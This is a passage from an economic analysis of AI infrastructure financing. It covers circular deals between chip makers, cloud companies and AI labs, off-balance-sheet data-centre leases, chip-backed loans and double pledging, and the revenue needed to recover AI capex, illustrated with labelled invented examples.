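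The result changes when the benefit to users is counted. Revenue grows with the square root of capacity if a 1% price cut makes people use 2% more, and with such demand, users value the service at twice what they pay for it. The best amount of capex for society is then 400, so the five competitors build too little. But the build-out may also harm other people, for example by raising their electricity bills. If that reduces its total value to society to one and a half times revenue, the best amount is 225, and the companies spend 44% too much.

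Rungcharoenkitkul compares investment with the "social returns from the technology", which in principle include benefits to users. His estimate of 1.5 therefore depends on the size of those returns, which are at least as hard to predict as the companies' profits. If AI is worth much more to its users than they pay for it, the excess investment could be smaller than he estimates, or zero.

The people who paid for the data centres could still lose money. In the example where users value AI at twice what they pay, suppose the companies have spent 324 and AI then turns out to be half as productive. Users still get service worth 360, so the build-out was worth its cost to society. But the companies take in only 180, so they and their lenders lose 144.

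## Circular financing between chip makers, cloud companies and AI labs

Some of the money in the AI race comes from circular deals, in which suppliers invest in their own customers. The supplier may be a chip maker such as Nvidia or a cloud company such as Microsoft, and the customer is usually an AI lab. These deals can make demand for chips and computing power look stronger than it would be if customers had to raise all the money elsewhere.

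The BIS defines circular financing in two ways. The main text of Chapter I describes chip makers and hyperscalers taking stakes in AI labs or neoclouds, which promise to buy chips or computing power for several years. Hernández de Cos used nearly the same definition in Mumbai and added that the resulting links are "difficult to observe and, at times, difficult to value". The notes to the chapter's graphs cover only investments by hyperscalers in labs. In press coverage, Quartz (2026) included chip makers, while Fortune (2026) mentioned only hyperscalers. Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, the best-known example, fits only the definition in the main text.

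This makes the BIS's graph of circular financing hard to interpret. The graph uses multi-year commitments announced by April 2026 to divide the labs' spending, and the revenue of hyperscalers and chip makers, into circular and arm's-length amounts. The BIS concludes that "such arrangements" provide "a sizeable share of sector-wide financing and forward revenue", but it prints no totals. Its conclusion also covers leased data centres, which the notes to the graph do not mention. The BIS does not explain whether it counts a lab's whole purchase commitment as circular, or only the part that the supplier's investment could pay for.

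### One deal through the accounts

Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends the $10 billion on chips that cost the chip maker $3 billion to produce. All of this happens at the end of the year, so the lab has not yet begun to depreciate the chips. Ignoring tax, the deal changes the two companies' accounts as follows:

| $ billion | Chip maker | Lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
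| Revenue | 10 | 0 |
| Cost of chips sold | 3 | 0 |
| Profit | 7 | 0 |
| Change in cash | −3 | 0 |
| New asset | Lab shares, 10 | Chips, 10 |

Nothing here is improper, since the chip maker delivered real chips and the lab paid for them. But the $10 billion the chip maker invested came straight back to it, so in effect it traded chips that cost it $3 billion for shares in the lab. It has made a $7 billion profit only if those shares are worth $10 billion.

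Free cash flow does not show the problem because it includes the lab's payment, which counts as cash from operations, but excludes the chip maker's purchase of shares in the lab, which counts as a financial investment and not as capex. The chip maker's free cash flow therefore rises by $7 billion, even though the deal reduces its cash by $3 billion that year.

US accounting rules offer some protection. If a supplier pays more for a customer's shares than they are worth, it must treat the excess as a discount on its products. If the lab's shares were worth only $6 billion, the chip maker would report revenue of $6 billion and a profit of $3 billion. But an unlisted lab's shares have no market price. The best evidence of their value is often the latest funding round, and the supplier may have been one of the main buyers in it.

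Suppose the lab fails a year later and its creditors take everything it owns. The chip maker writes its shares in the lab down from $10 billion to zero. Over the two years, it has lost the $3 billion it spent making the chips. The earlier year's accounts still show $10 billion of revenue, and the write-down usually appears as an investment loss, below operating profit. The lab had valued its chips at $8 billion, after one year of depreciation over a five-year life, but the creditors get only what a buyer will pay for them.

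A large chip maker could absorb a $3 billion loss, but losing future orders would hurt it more. If investors had expected the lab to place the same order every year, and valued the chip maker at 20 times its annual profit, the $7 billion of profit from each year's order accounted for $140 billion of its market value.

### What the companies have agreed

Nvidia and OpenAI have repeatedly changed their arrangement. In September 2025 they signed a letter of intent, which is usually not binding, for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI built data centres with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia warned investors that November that it might never sign a final agreement. By February 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was calling the $100 billion "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). Nvidia instead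 took a $30 billion equity stake, as Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports. OpenAI was to be an early customer for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, with deliveries starting in the autumn.

Although this looked like a retreat, The News International in July described a reported guarantee of $250 billion from Nvidia that would allow OpenAI to lease a data centre. Nvidia would pay only if OpenAI did not, so this amount is not comparable with $30 billion spent on shares. As an invented example, if OpenAI had a 10% chance of defaulting on the whole amount and the landlord could recover half by finding another tenant, the guarantee would cost Nvidia $12.5 billion on average. In the worst case, Nvidia would owe the full $250 billion, which is more than its sales of about $216 billion in the year to January 2026.

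A guarantee is not an equity stake, so it falls outside both of the BIS's definitions. Under the broader definition, Nvidia's support for OpenAI shrank from a possible $100 billion to $30 billion. But if the guarantee goes ahead as reported, the most Nvidia could lose will rise to $280 billion.

In October 2025, AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, granted OpenAI a warrant, which gives it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. In return, OpenAI is to install enough AMD chips to draw six gigawatts of electricity, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. OpenAI earns the right to buy the shares in stages, as it installs chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. At the highest target, $600, the full 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

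The warrant is binding but conditional, and AMD paid no cash for the order. Its shareholders bear the cost, because they will own a smaller part of the company. This deal does not fit the BIS's definitions either, because the customer receives a stake in the supplier. The accounting is stricter than for Nvidia's share purchase, as AMD has to subtract the warrant's value from its revenue. The deduction is based on the value on the day AMD granted the warrant, so a later rise in the share price does not increase it.

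In November 2025 Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing power, running on Nvidia chips, from Microsoft's cloud business, Azure. Under the same agreement, Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Nvidia's money can therefore return to it when Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing power and Microsoft buys Nvidia's chips. Anthropic's February 2026 funding round included part of both investments.

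In October 2025 OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services from Microsoft. This was the largest commitment by an AI lab to a cloud company that owned part of it. Microsoft had by then paid about $12 billion into OpenAI over several years.

The following table compares the suppliers' investments with what the labs promised to buy:

| Purchase commitment | Lab will buy, $ billion | Supplier's investment, $ billion | Investment as share of purchases |
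| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Anthropic from Azure, counting Microsoft and Nvidia | 30 | up to 15 | up to 50% |
| Anthropic from Azure, counting Microsoft only | 30 | up to 5 | up to 17% |
| OpenAI from Azure | 250 | about 12 | about 5% |

The word "circular" is misleading for OpenAI's Azure contract with Microsoft. Even if OpenAI had kept every dollar from Microsoft to spend on Azure, it would still need to get about 95% of the money elsewhere. Microsoft's main risk is that OpenAI's customers and other investors will not provide it. If the BIS's graph counts such contracts in full, it greatly overstates how much money returns to the companies that supplied it, though it may still give a fair idea of how much revenue depends on the labs.

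### How trouble at a lab would reach its suppliers

When a chip maker invests in an AI lab that buys its chips, the investment can distort the chip maker's sales growth much more than its total sales. Suppose a lab spent $25 billion on chips last year and $40 billion this year, and the chip maker invested nothing in the lab before this year, when it invested $10 billion. The chip maker's money could account for a quarter of this year's sales to the lab, but two thirds of the increase. Investors who expect the increase to continue may be relying on the chip maker to keep investing. The European Central Bank warns in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, that circular financing is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

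These are upper limits, because the lab might have raised the $10 billion from someone else. If other investors were eager to buy its shares, the chip maker's involvement changed who owns the lab but had little effect on how many chips the lab bought. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that was the case.

If a lab failed, a chip maker might have to pay out on guarantees at the same time as it lost its investment and a customer. For a cloud company, the lost orders alone could be very large. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts, or roughly $280 billion. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft would not lose that amount in cash, because it would no longer have to provide the services, but it might already have built data centres for them.

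Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the US Federal Reserve's November Financial Stability Report, describes how chip makers support their customers' borrowing by guaranteeing that the chips pledged as collateral will keep a certain value. If a chip maker guarantees that a customer's chips will be worth $4 billion when a loan ends, and they turn out to be worth $1 billion, it owes $3 billion. Used chips are most likely to be that cheap when demand for new ones is weak, so the chip maker would have to pay just as its own sales are falling.

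According to Yicai, the Fed calls these debt deals "circular financing" when the chip maker or hyperscaler also owns shares in the borrower, which the Fed says is usually the case. This covers a risk that the BIS's definitions leave out. The Fed adds that these companies could suffer much more in a downturn than one would expect from the debts on their balance sheets.

The Fed also tried to measure such obligations. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that the Fed found more than $2 trillion of value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts at seven companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and the chip designer Broadcom. A take-or-pay contract obliges the buyer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. The total includes contracts with suppliers in which the buyer has no stake, so it is not an estimate of circular financing. It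 is also a maximum, not adjusted for when the payments fall due or how likely they are.

Fed Governor Michael Barr said in a November speech that these obligations have grown faster than the companies' recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). Lichtenberg quotes Barr's concern that in a sell-off it is "hard to know where risk resides". An investor who cannot tell which supplier has guaranteed which lab may sell shares in all of them.

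Rising share prices can strengthen these links. When a lab sells new shares at a higher price, its existing investors may record a profit on the shares they already own. Amazon's results for the third quarter of 2025 included a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its stake in Anthropic, although it had not received that money in cash. Higher reported profits can support the supplier's share price. The connection is more direct in AMD's case. Its shares rose by nearly a quarter on the day it announced the OpenAI deal, which made the warrant more valuable and gave OpenAI more potential money for chips. A fall in AMD's share price would reduce that amount.

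Circular stakes spread losses from one firm to another. According to *The AI investment race*, they also make a bust more likely because they help companies commit money early.

### Lucent, Nortel and Winstar

Telephone equipment makers did something similar in the late 1990s, called vendor financing. Lucent and Nortel, two of the largest, lent money to new telecom companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. By 2000 Lucent had committed to lend its customers about $8 billion, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue, and Nortel had committed several billion. The customers had not yet drawn much of this money.

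In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one of its customers, Winstar, a start-up that used radio links to connect office buildings to telephone and internet networks. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. A US bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could report higher revenue. The court ordered Lucent to return about $188 million that Winstar had repaid shortly before the bankruptcy.

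Lucent's annual revenue fell from around $30 billion in 2000 to about $12 billion in 2002. Bad loans to customers were costly, but much smaller than the fall in sales. Telecom companies that had paid with their own money also stopped buying. As in the invented example, the supplier stood to lose much more than the money it had put into its customers.

Winstar had to repay the money it owed Lucent and could go bankrupt if it failed to, but an AI lab does not have to repay a supplier that buys its shares. Nvidia's $30 billion stake is therefore safer for OpenAI and its creditors than a $30 billion loan would be. A guaranteed lease is closer to what Lucent did, because the lab has to pay rent every year and the supplier has to pay if the lab cannot.

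The companies providing the money are also financially stronger this time. According to Yicai, the Fed expects the pace of AI investment to soon exceed that of the telecom boom, but says strong cash flow reduced the hyperscalers' need to borrow, at least until this year. Lucent's finances, by contrast, were already deteriorating when its customers began to fail.

### The case for circular deals

Suppliers have long financed their customers, often with good reason. Car makers lend to their customers, and aircraft manufacturers sometimes help airlines pay for planes. A supplier knows what its product is worth second-hand and may be able to resell it, so it can judge the risk better than a bank. Nvidia probably understands OpenAI's plans for its chips better than most lenders do. But Nvidia's guarantee depends on a single company, whereas a car maker spreads its loans over many thousands of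 buyers, most of whom will keep their jobs.

A more important defence is that the labs use what they buy. Winstar took equipment it did not yet need, whereas the labs and the cloud companies have been short of computing power. Customers outside the circle are also paying the labs more for their services, so the labs can increasingly buy chips with money that did not come from a chip maker. The chip maker's early investment then looks like ordinary support for a young company.

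However, the shortage of computing power does not show that the deals will pay off, because a chip can be in constant use and still not earn back its price. In the invented deal, the lab has to recover $10 billion over the chips' five-year life, or $2 billion a year after paying for electricity, staff and everything else. If it earns $3 billion a year after those expenses, the chips pay for themselves and the chip maker's shares in the lab may well be worth more than it paid for them. But even with the chips fully used, the lab might earn only $1 billion a year and lose half of the money.

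The suppliers may be able to afford some failures. The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026) quotes John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, as saying that companies with high earnings were managing the increase in borrowing and that he was "not as worried about the financial stability from the leverage right now". His argument is strong for Nvidia's $30 billion stake, since Nvidia could lose all of it and remain very profitable. It is weaker for the $250 billion guarantee, because Nvidia's high earnings come from selling AI chips. If demand for AI collapsed and OpenAI could not pay its rent as a result, Nvidia would have to cover the rent while its other customers were also cutting their orders.

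## Leased data centres, hidden debt and assets pledged twice

Nvidia's reported guarantee for OpenAI covers the rent on a data centre that another company would own. Hyperscalers similarly rent many of their sites from separate vehicles that carry the debt. Bankers say such off-balance-sheet deals are becoming the usual way to finance AI data centres, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal.

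The BIS described the typical deal in its March box, written by the economists Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. A group of investors, called sponsors, sets up a vehicle to own the data centre and puts in equity. The hyperscaler often takes a minority stake.
2. The vehicle borrows the rest of the money privately from credit funds and other institutions.
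3. It buys or builds the data centre.
4. The hyperscaler signs a lease, or promises to buy computing capacity, and may add guarantees.
5. The vehicle uses the rent to pay its lenders, and the sponsors keep what is left.

Only the vehicle owes the lenders. The hyperscaler owes the vehicle rent, plus anything it has guaranteed. The debt therefore appears on the vehicle's balance sheet. The hyperscaler's balance sheet shows its minority stake and, once the lease begins, a liability for the rent. Eren and his colleagues call these obligations "shadow borrowing".

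These deals also make capex look smaller. If a hyperscaler builds a $10 billion data centre, the cost reduces its free cash flow during construction. If it instead rents the building under an ordinary operating lease, its free cash flow falls gradually as it pays the rent.

### Meta's ventures in Louisiana and Texas

Meta has disclosed the main terms of two such deals, one with the investment firm Blue Owl for the Hyperion campus in Louisiana and one with BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas.

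| | Hyperion | El Paso |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Ownership | Blue Owl funds 80%, Meta 20% | BlackRock funds 80%, Meta 20% |
| Development cost | $27 billion | $14 billion |
| Debt | about $27 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Cash paid to Meta at the start | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| First lease term | 4 years | 4 years |
| Longest possible lease | 20 years | 20 years |
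| Value Meta guarantees, at first | $28 billion | $13 billion |

Meta (2025) said in its Hyperion announcement that debt would fund part of the capital Blue Owl was raising. Fortune (2025) reported that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, which are named Beignet. Meta (2026) similarly described the El Paso debt as a source of money for BlackRock's investment. That debt exceeds $11.2 billion, BlackRock's 80% share of the development cost. The difference probably covers fees and interest due before the campus opens in 2028.

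The El Paso debt equals 89% of the development cost, a level of borrowing that would be extraordinary for Meta as a whole. The Columbia economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) warns in *Financing the AI Buildout* that these vehicles can raise leverage on the data centres even when the hyperscaler's reported leverage stays low.

Neither development cost includes the chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt campus, the size of the El Paso campus, costs about $41 billion, and that computing equipment makes up about two thirds of that. The venture's $14 billion is close to the remaining third. Equipping the campus could therefore cost about another $27 billion, and Meta would have to replace much of that equipment to keep the site up to date for 20 years.

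### How an exit clause shifts the risk

Meta's initial four-year lease at Hyperion is short for such an expensive building. Bisnow, a property news site, puts the usual minimum for a hyperscale lease at ten years. Meta will pay about $12.3 billion in rent over those four years. The bonds pay interest of roughly 6.6%, so even if all the rent went to the bondholders, they would still be owed more than $21 billion when Meta could first leave.

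If a tenant can leave a 20-year lease after four years, lenders can count on only four years of rent. The tenant is also most likely to leave when similar space is cheaper elsewhere, and a new tenant will then pay less too.

To make lenders accept this, Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed threshold, Meta pays the difference, provided certain conditions are met. The threshold starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. Suppose that after four years it has fallen to $25 billion and lenders are still owed $21 billion (both are invented figures):

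| Value of the campus, $ billion | Meta's payment | Lenders' loss without the guarantee | Lenders' loss with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 15 | 11 | 0 |

The guarantee returns most of the risk to Meta, which can leave cheaply only if the campus has kept its value. In the worst of these cases, leaving costs Meta $15 billion at once, while staying another four years costs about $12.3 billion if the rent does not change. Meta might therefore renew the lease on a campus it barely needs.

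Lenders still bear some risk because the guarantee covers only the first 16 years, has conditions, and depends on Meta being able to pay. Meta's high credit rating makes this last risk small for now.

Oracle has kept more of the risk. Its data centre leases generally run for 15 to 19 years, and it has warned that its customers' contracts may not match those leases, according to Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026). Its contract with OpenAI, reportedly worth $300 billion, runs for about five years. If OpenAI did not renew, Oracle would owe rent for another decade or more on the sites it had leased to serve OpenAI.

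Alphabet has also taken on risk from data centres that other companies rent. By the end of September 2026 it had guaranteed $48.0 billion of their rent, up from $16.9 billion nine months earlier, and had promised to guarantee a further $27.7 billion. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) explains that if a tenant defaults, Alphabet pays the rent and can use the space itself or sublet it. Developers can therefore rely on Alphabet's credit when they borrow to build for young AI companies. Alphabet does not name the tenants or the developers, so a tenant's lenders may not know whether Alphabet has guaranteed its rent.

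### How a likely payment can stay out of the accounts

Meta keeps the Hyperion debt off its balance sheet because it has concluded that it does not control the venture. Under US accounting rules, a company must include a vehicle's debt if it both directs the activities that matter most to the vehicle's finances and stands to take a significant share of the vehicle's losses or gains. Meta owns only 20%, but it manages construction, will be the only tenant at first and guarantees the value of the campus. Whether it must include the debt therefore depends heavily on which activities matter most.

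A company may also face more risk from a lease than it reports, as the credit rating agency Moody's explains in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). The company counts rent from a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a likelihood above 70%. It records a payment under a residual value guarantee only if that payment is probable, which it can't be unless the lease is likely to end.

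Suppose Meta thinks it has a 60% chance of renewing the lease. It does not record the later rent, because renewal is not certain enough, or the guarantee, because leaving is not probable. But it will have to either renew or leave. If renewing costs $12.3 billion and leaving costs $10 billion on average, Meta has an expected cost of $11.4 billion that does not appear in its accounts.

Meta followed this pattern in its 2025 accounts. It disclosed the $12.3 billion in rent for the first four years and the size of the guarantee, but recorded no liability for the guarantee because it did not consider a payment probable. If Meta stayed for all 20 years at the same rent, it would pay about $62 billion.

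Moody's does not accuse the companies of breaking the rules. It thinks the uncertainty about whether they will renew their leases is real, because a company that renews must also decide whether to buy a new generation of chips. But it wants companies to report changes in the expected cost of their guarantees, and says it may add some of that cost to its own measure of their debt.

### Over a trillion dollars of leases that have not begun

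Companies do disclose leases they have signed but not started, in the notes to their accounts. They add the liability to their balance sheets only when the landlord hands over the building. The total for the BIS's five hyperscalers has grown very quickly:

| Latest filings as of | Leases not yet begun, $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | 231 |
| End of 2025 | 662 |
| August 2026 | 1,090 |
| November 2026 | 1,304 |

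The first two totals come from Moody's and the third from Reuters. The last comes from *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026), which found that Alphabet's commitments had risen by 53% in one quarter and Meta's by 28%. Microsoft's grew from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in its last fiscal year, according to 9fin, a debt-market news service.

"Hidden debt" is a slightly unfair name for these leases. Reuters points out that companies disclose them in their filings and that rating agencies may already count some of them. S&P's forecast of Oracle's debt, for example, includes $260 billion of leases that have not yet started.

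The total also cannot be added directly to what the companies owe, because it includes future rent at full value, with no discount for later payment. A 15-year lease at $1 billion a year counts as $15 billion in the notes. At an interest rate of 5%, those payments are worth about $10.4 billion on the day the lease begins, which is roughly the amount that would appear on the balance sheet. Some of the leases are also unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's leases of warehouses and aircraft.

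But the total leaves out a lot. It includes only the first four years of Hyperion and excludes Alphabet's guarantees for other tenants. It also excludes commitments to buy chips, memory and other supplies. Morgan Stanley put those commitments at $1.7 trillion for the five hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026).

The notes are not detailed enough for investors to trace a loss. In *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), part of its accounts for the first quarter, Meta reported $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet started. They cover data centres, colocations (space in shared data centres) and network infrastructure, start as late as 2036 and run for between just over one year and 30 years. Investors can see roughly how much Meta has promised to pay, but not which landlords depend on the rent or how much those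 landlords have borrowed.

Companies also classify data centre contracts differently. The payments company PayPal includes data centres among its leases, while its competitor Block treats the cost of similar facilities as a product development expense, according to Bloomberg Tax's *AI Data Center Craze Demands Lease Accounting Judgment Calls* (2026). Comparing companies' lease totals can therefore be misleading, even when each has followed the rules.

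### Loans secured on chips

Some AI companies borrow against the chips instead of the building. In 2023 the neocloud CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion in loans secured on Nvidia's H100 chips, and it has since raised much larger amounts in a similar way. In these deals, a subsidiary usually owns the chips and pledges them and its expected customer payments to the lenders.

Moody's puts the useful life of a data centre's key equipment at four to six years, but resale values can fall faster than this suggests because buyers compare old chips with the newest ones. Cloud companies charged up to $8 an hour for an H100 in 2023, but many charged $2 to $3 in 2025. Feeley's opinion piece *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs* (2026) describes chips as collateral with "a short clock".

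Lenders deal with this by demanding quick repayment. Suppose a neocloud borrows $80 million against $100 million of chips, which lose 35% of their remaining value each year. The rate is invented, but a loan repaid in equal instalments would look like this:

| End of year | Value of chips, $ million | Owed on a four-year loan | Owed on a five-year loan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 65 | 60 | 64 |
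| 2 | 42 | 40 | 48 |
| 3 | 27 | 20 | 32 |
| 4 | 18 | 0 | 16 |

The chips are always worth enough to cover the balance on the four-year loan, but on a five-year loan the balance exceeds their value at the end of the second and third years. In a bust, chip prices could fall much faster and leave even the four-year loan short of collateral.

The lender's main protection is therefore the customer's contract. If Microsoft has agreed to rent the chips for the whole life of the loan, their resale price matters only if Microsoft stops paying or the neocloud fails to provide the service. A neocloud that rents out its chips by the hour offers lenders much less security.

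### How two lenders can end up with the same collateral

The BIS warns of "the same asset being pledged multiple times". It does not name any AI company that has done this, or say whether it is referring to fraud.

Several lenders can legally have a claim on the same asset. A second lender may agree to be repaid after the first in return for a higher interest rate. A sponsor can also borrow against its shares in a vehicle that already has debt, so the same rent has to support two loans. This becomes a problem when one lender does not know about the other.

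In the United States, a lender usually registers its claim on equipment by filing a notice with a state office under the borrower's legal name. The notice can describe the collateral in general terms, and no official checks that the equipment exists. A search under one subsidiary's name will not find a claim against another subsidiary that has pledged the same servers. If a neocloud moves servers between data centres or subsidiaries, its lenders may have to check serial numbers to find out who has a claim on which machine.

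Refinancing also creates an opportunity to pledge the same building twice. Developers often repay their construction loans by selling securities backed by the finished building and its rent. *Data Center Leases*, a report by the rating agency KBRA, puts sales of data centre securities at $27 billion in 2025. The construction lender should give up its claim on the building when it is repaid, but a dishonest borrower might try to sell the securities without repaying the loan.

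Two bankruptcies in September 2025 show how this can happen in other industries. Tricolor sold used cars and lent customers the money to buy them. US prosecutors accused its executives of pledging the same car loans to more than one lender, and alleged that the company had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral when only about $1.4 billion existed. Investigators looked into whether First Brands, a maker of car parts, had sold the same customer invoices more than once. The founders of both companies denied wrongdoing.

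The first lender to register its claim is usually repaid first. Suppose two lenders each lend $80 million against the same $100 million of chips, and the borrower defaults after a year without repaying anything. The chips sell for $65 million. The first lender loses $15 million, while the second has no collateral left and could lose all $80 million. If the lenders spend another year in court over who was first, the chips may be worth only $42 million by the time they sell.

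Data centres are probably harder to pledge twice than car loans. Tricolor had many thousands of small loans, whereas a data centre is a single building that has a public land record and that lenders can inspect. Chips are easier to move, but lenders can identify them by serial number. Future customer payments may be the easiest to pledge twice, because a lender cannot inspect them and may have to rely on the borrower's word that nobody else has a claim on them.

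## What could end the boom

The BIS's main worry is that customers will never pay enough for AI to cover the leases and loans for the data centres. Shortages of power and equipment, or higher interest rates, could also end the boom.

AI companies' revenue can grow quickly and still fall short of expectations. OpenAI's sales nearly tripled in a year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). But Nvidia's shares fell nearly 8% on 4 December 2026. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) attributes the fall partly to a report that OpenAI was missing its own revenue targets and partly to another that Nvidia might delay a regulatory filing. The BIS said in June that share prices often imply faster earnings growth than even successful technology companies have achieved so far.

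### How much revenue the spending needs

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on data centres and want their money back with a return of 10% a year. If the data centres earn the same amount every year for n years, that amount has to be

$1 trillion × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10⁻ⁿ).

This is what must remain after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. The table's last column assumes that these costs take a quarter of revenue.

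| Useful life | Needed each year after running costs, $ billion | Revenue needed each year, $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 402 | 536 |
| 5 years | 264 | 352 |
| 8 years | 187 | 250 |

Buildings last longer than chips, which lowers the earnings needed. If a quarter of the money goes on buildings that last 20 years and the rest on equipment that lasts five, the data centres need to earn $227 billion a year after running costs, compared with $264 billion if everything lasted five years.

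Assuming level earnings is also optimistic, because older chips rent for less once better ones arrive. If earnings fall by 20% a year, data centres with a five-year life have to earn $377 billion in their first year.

Some of this revenue can come from advertising rather than from selling AI, because hyperscalers also use their data centres to improve search results and target ads. But each further trillion dollars of spending requires about the same amount of revenue again, and the hyperscalers may well spend another trillion in 2027.

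### How long AI chips stay useful

An owner will keep a chip running as long as it earns more than it costs to run. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour each chip uses about 13 cents of electricity an hour. Even with cooling and maintenance, the total is far below the typical 2025 rent of $2 to $3 an hour. Owners can also move old chips to less demanding work. An H100 could therefore stay in use for many years.

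But a longer life helps less if rents keep falling. If earnings fall by 20% a year, extending the life from five years to eight reduces the amount needed in the first year by only 14%, to $325 billion.

A shortage of electricity can also make it worth replacing chips that still work. Suppose old chips earn $1 an hour for each kilowatt they use, while new ones earn $3 but cost $1.20 an hour to buy and finance. With power to spare, the owner would keep the old chips and install new ones beside them. If the site cannot get more power, replacing the old chips raises its hourly earnings per kilowatt from $1 to $1.80 after the cost of the new chips. A shortage of new chips, by contrast, keeps old ones in use longer.

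The companies disagree about how long the hardware will last. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so quickly, while Meta raised its assumption to five and a half. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* points out that chips could also lose value early if developers change how they design models, or if more efficient hardware replaces the chips for running models. No full generation of chips from the current boom has yet reached the end of its life.

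### What customers pay now

The two largest AI labs reported very different third quarters:

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, $ billion | 17.0 | about 10 |
| Compared with the second quarter | up 47% | up almost 50% |
| Compared with a year earlier | 12 times as much | nearly 3 times as much |
| Operating loss, $ billion | 0.6 | 10.9 (adjusted) |

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and then a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic blames this mainly on computing power bought at short notice. It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19%.

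OpenAI is much further from making a profit. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the company's operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. But revenue grew faster, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09.

Together, the two labs took in about $27 billion, or $108 billion at an annual rate. This is less than a third of the $352 billion needed to recover $1 trillion over five years.

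Adding the cloud companies' revenue to close the gap would count some money twice. Suppose a bank pays Anthropic $100 to use its models, and Anthropic pays Google $60 of that for computing power. Together, Anthropic and Google report $160 of revenue, but the bank paid only $100. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter, as Gerut reported in Fortune, and part of that came from AI labs. Much of the rest came from ordinary services such as storage and office software. Only what other customers paid Google for AI should be added to the labs' $27 billion, and that amount cannot be determined from Google Cloud's total.

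Investors, rather than the labs' customers, are clearly paying for part of the computing power that cloud companies count as sales to the labs. The two labs had operating costs of about $38 billion in the quarter, $11 billion more than their revenue, though not all of those costs were cash.

There is still a good case that revenue from customers will catch up with the spending. If the labs kept growing at their third-quarter pace, their revenue would pass $352 billion a year in about nine months. Anthropic needed more computing power than it had secured, so it had to buy expensive capacity at short notice. Its customers also used much more AI. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. AI models are improving quickly, and more capable models can do work that customers would not have paid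 to try with earlier ones.

However, growth that fast rarely lasts, and at 15% a quarter the labs would need more than two years to reach the same level. OpenAI may already have slowed. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Annualised revenue extrapolates a recent sales pace to a whole year, so it is less reliable than the quarterly accounts. Landymore notes that in October OpenAI gave a figure $20 billion lower than the one it had given investors a month before.

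Two flat months at OpenAI are weak evidence of total demand for AI, because customers may have moved to Anthropic or another competitor. But they could still hurt companies that have built or leased data centres for OpenAI, such as Oracle. If the labs compete by cutting prices more sharply, people could use far more AI without paying enough to cover its cost.

### How shortages can lead to overbuilding

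The BIS calls the second danger a "supply side roadblock". Data centre developers who want their own gas-fired power compete for some of the manufacturing capacity used to make gas turbines for liquefied natural gas plants. Makers of those turbines had order backlogs of three to five years even before the war in Iran. The war also cut supplies of Qatari helium, which chip makers use for cooling and cleaning, although some large Asian technology companies said they had enough in stock. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* reports that the International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025.

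Delays are expensive because chips lose value while they sit unused. Suppose a company has spent $1 trillion on data centres with a five-year life, but has to wait a year for a grid connection. It then has four years left to recover the money and a year's missed return to make up. It now needs to earn $347 billion a year after running costs, up from $264 billion, even though demand for AI has not changed.

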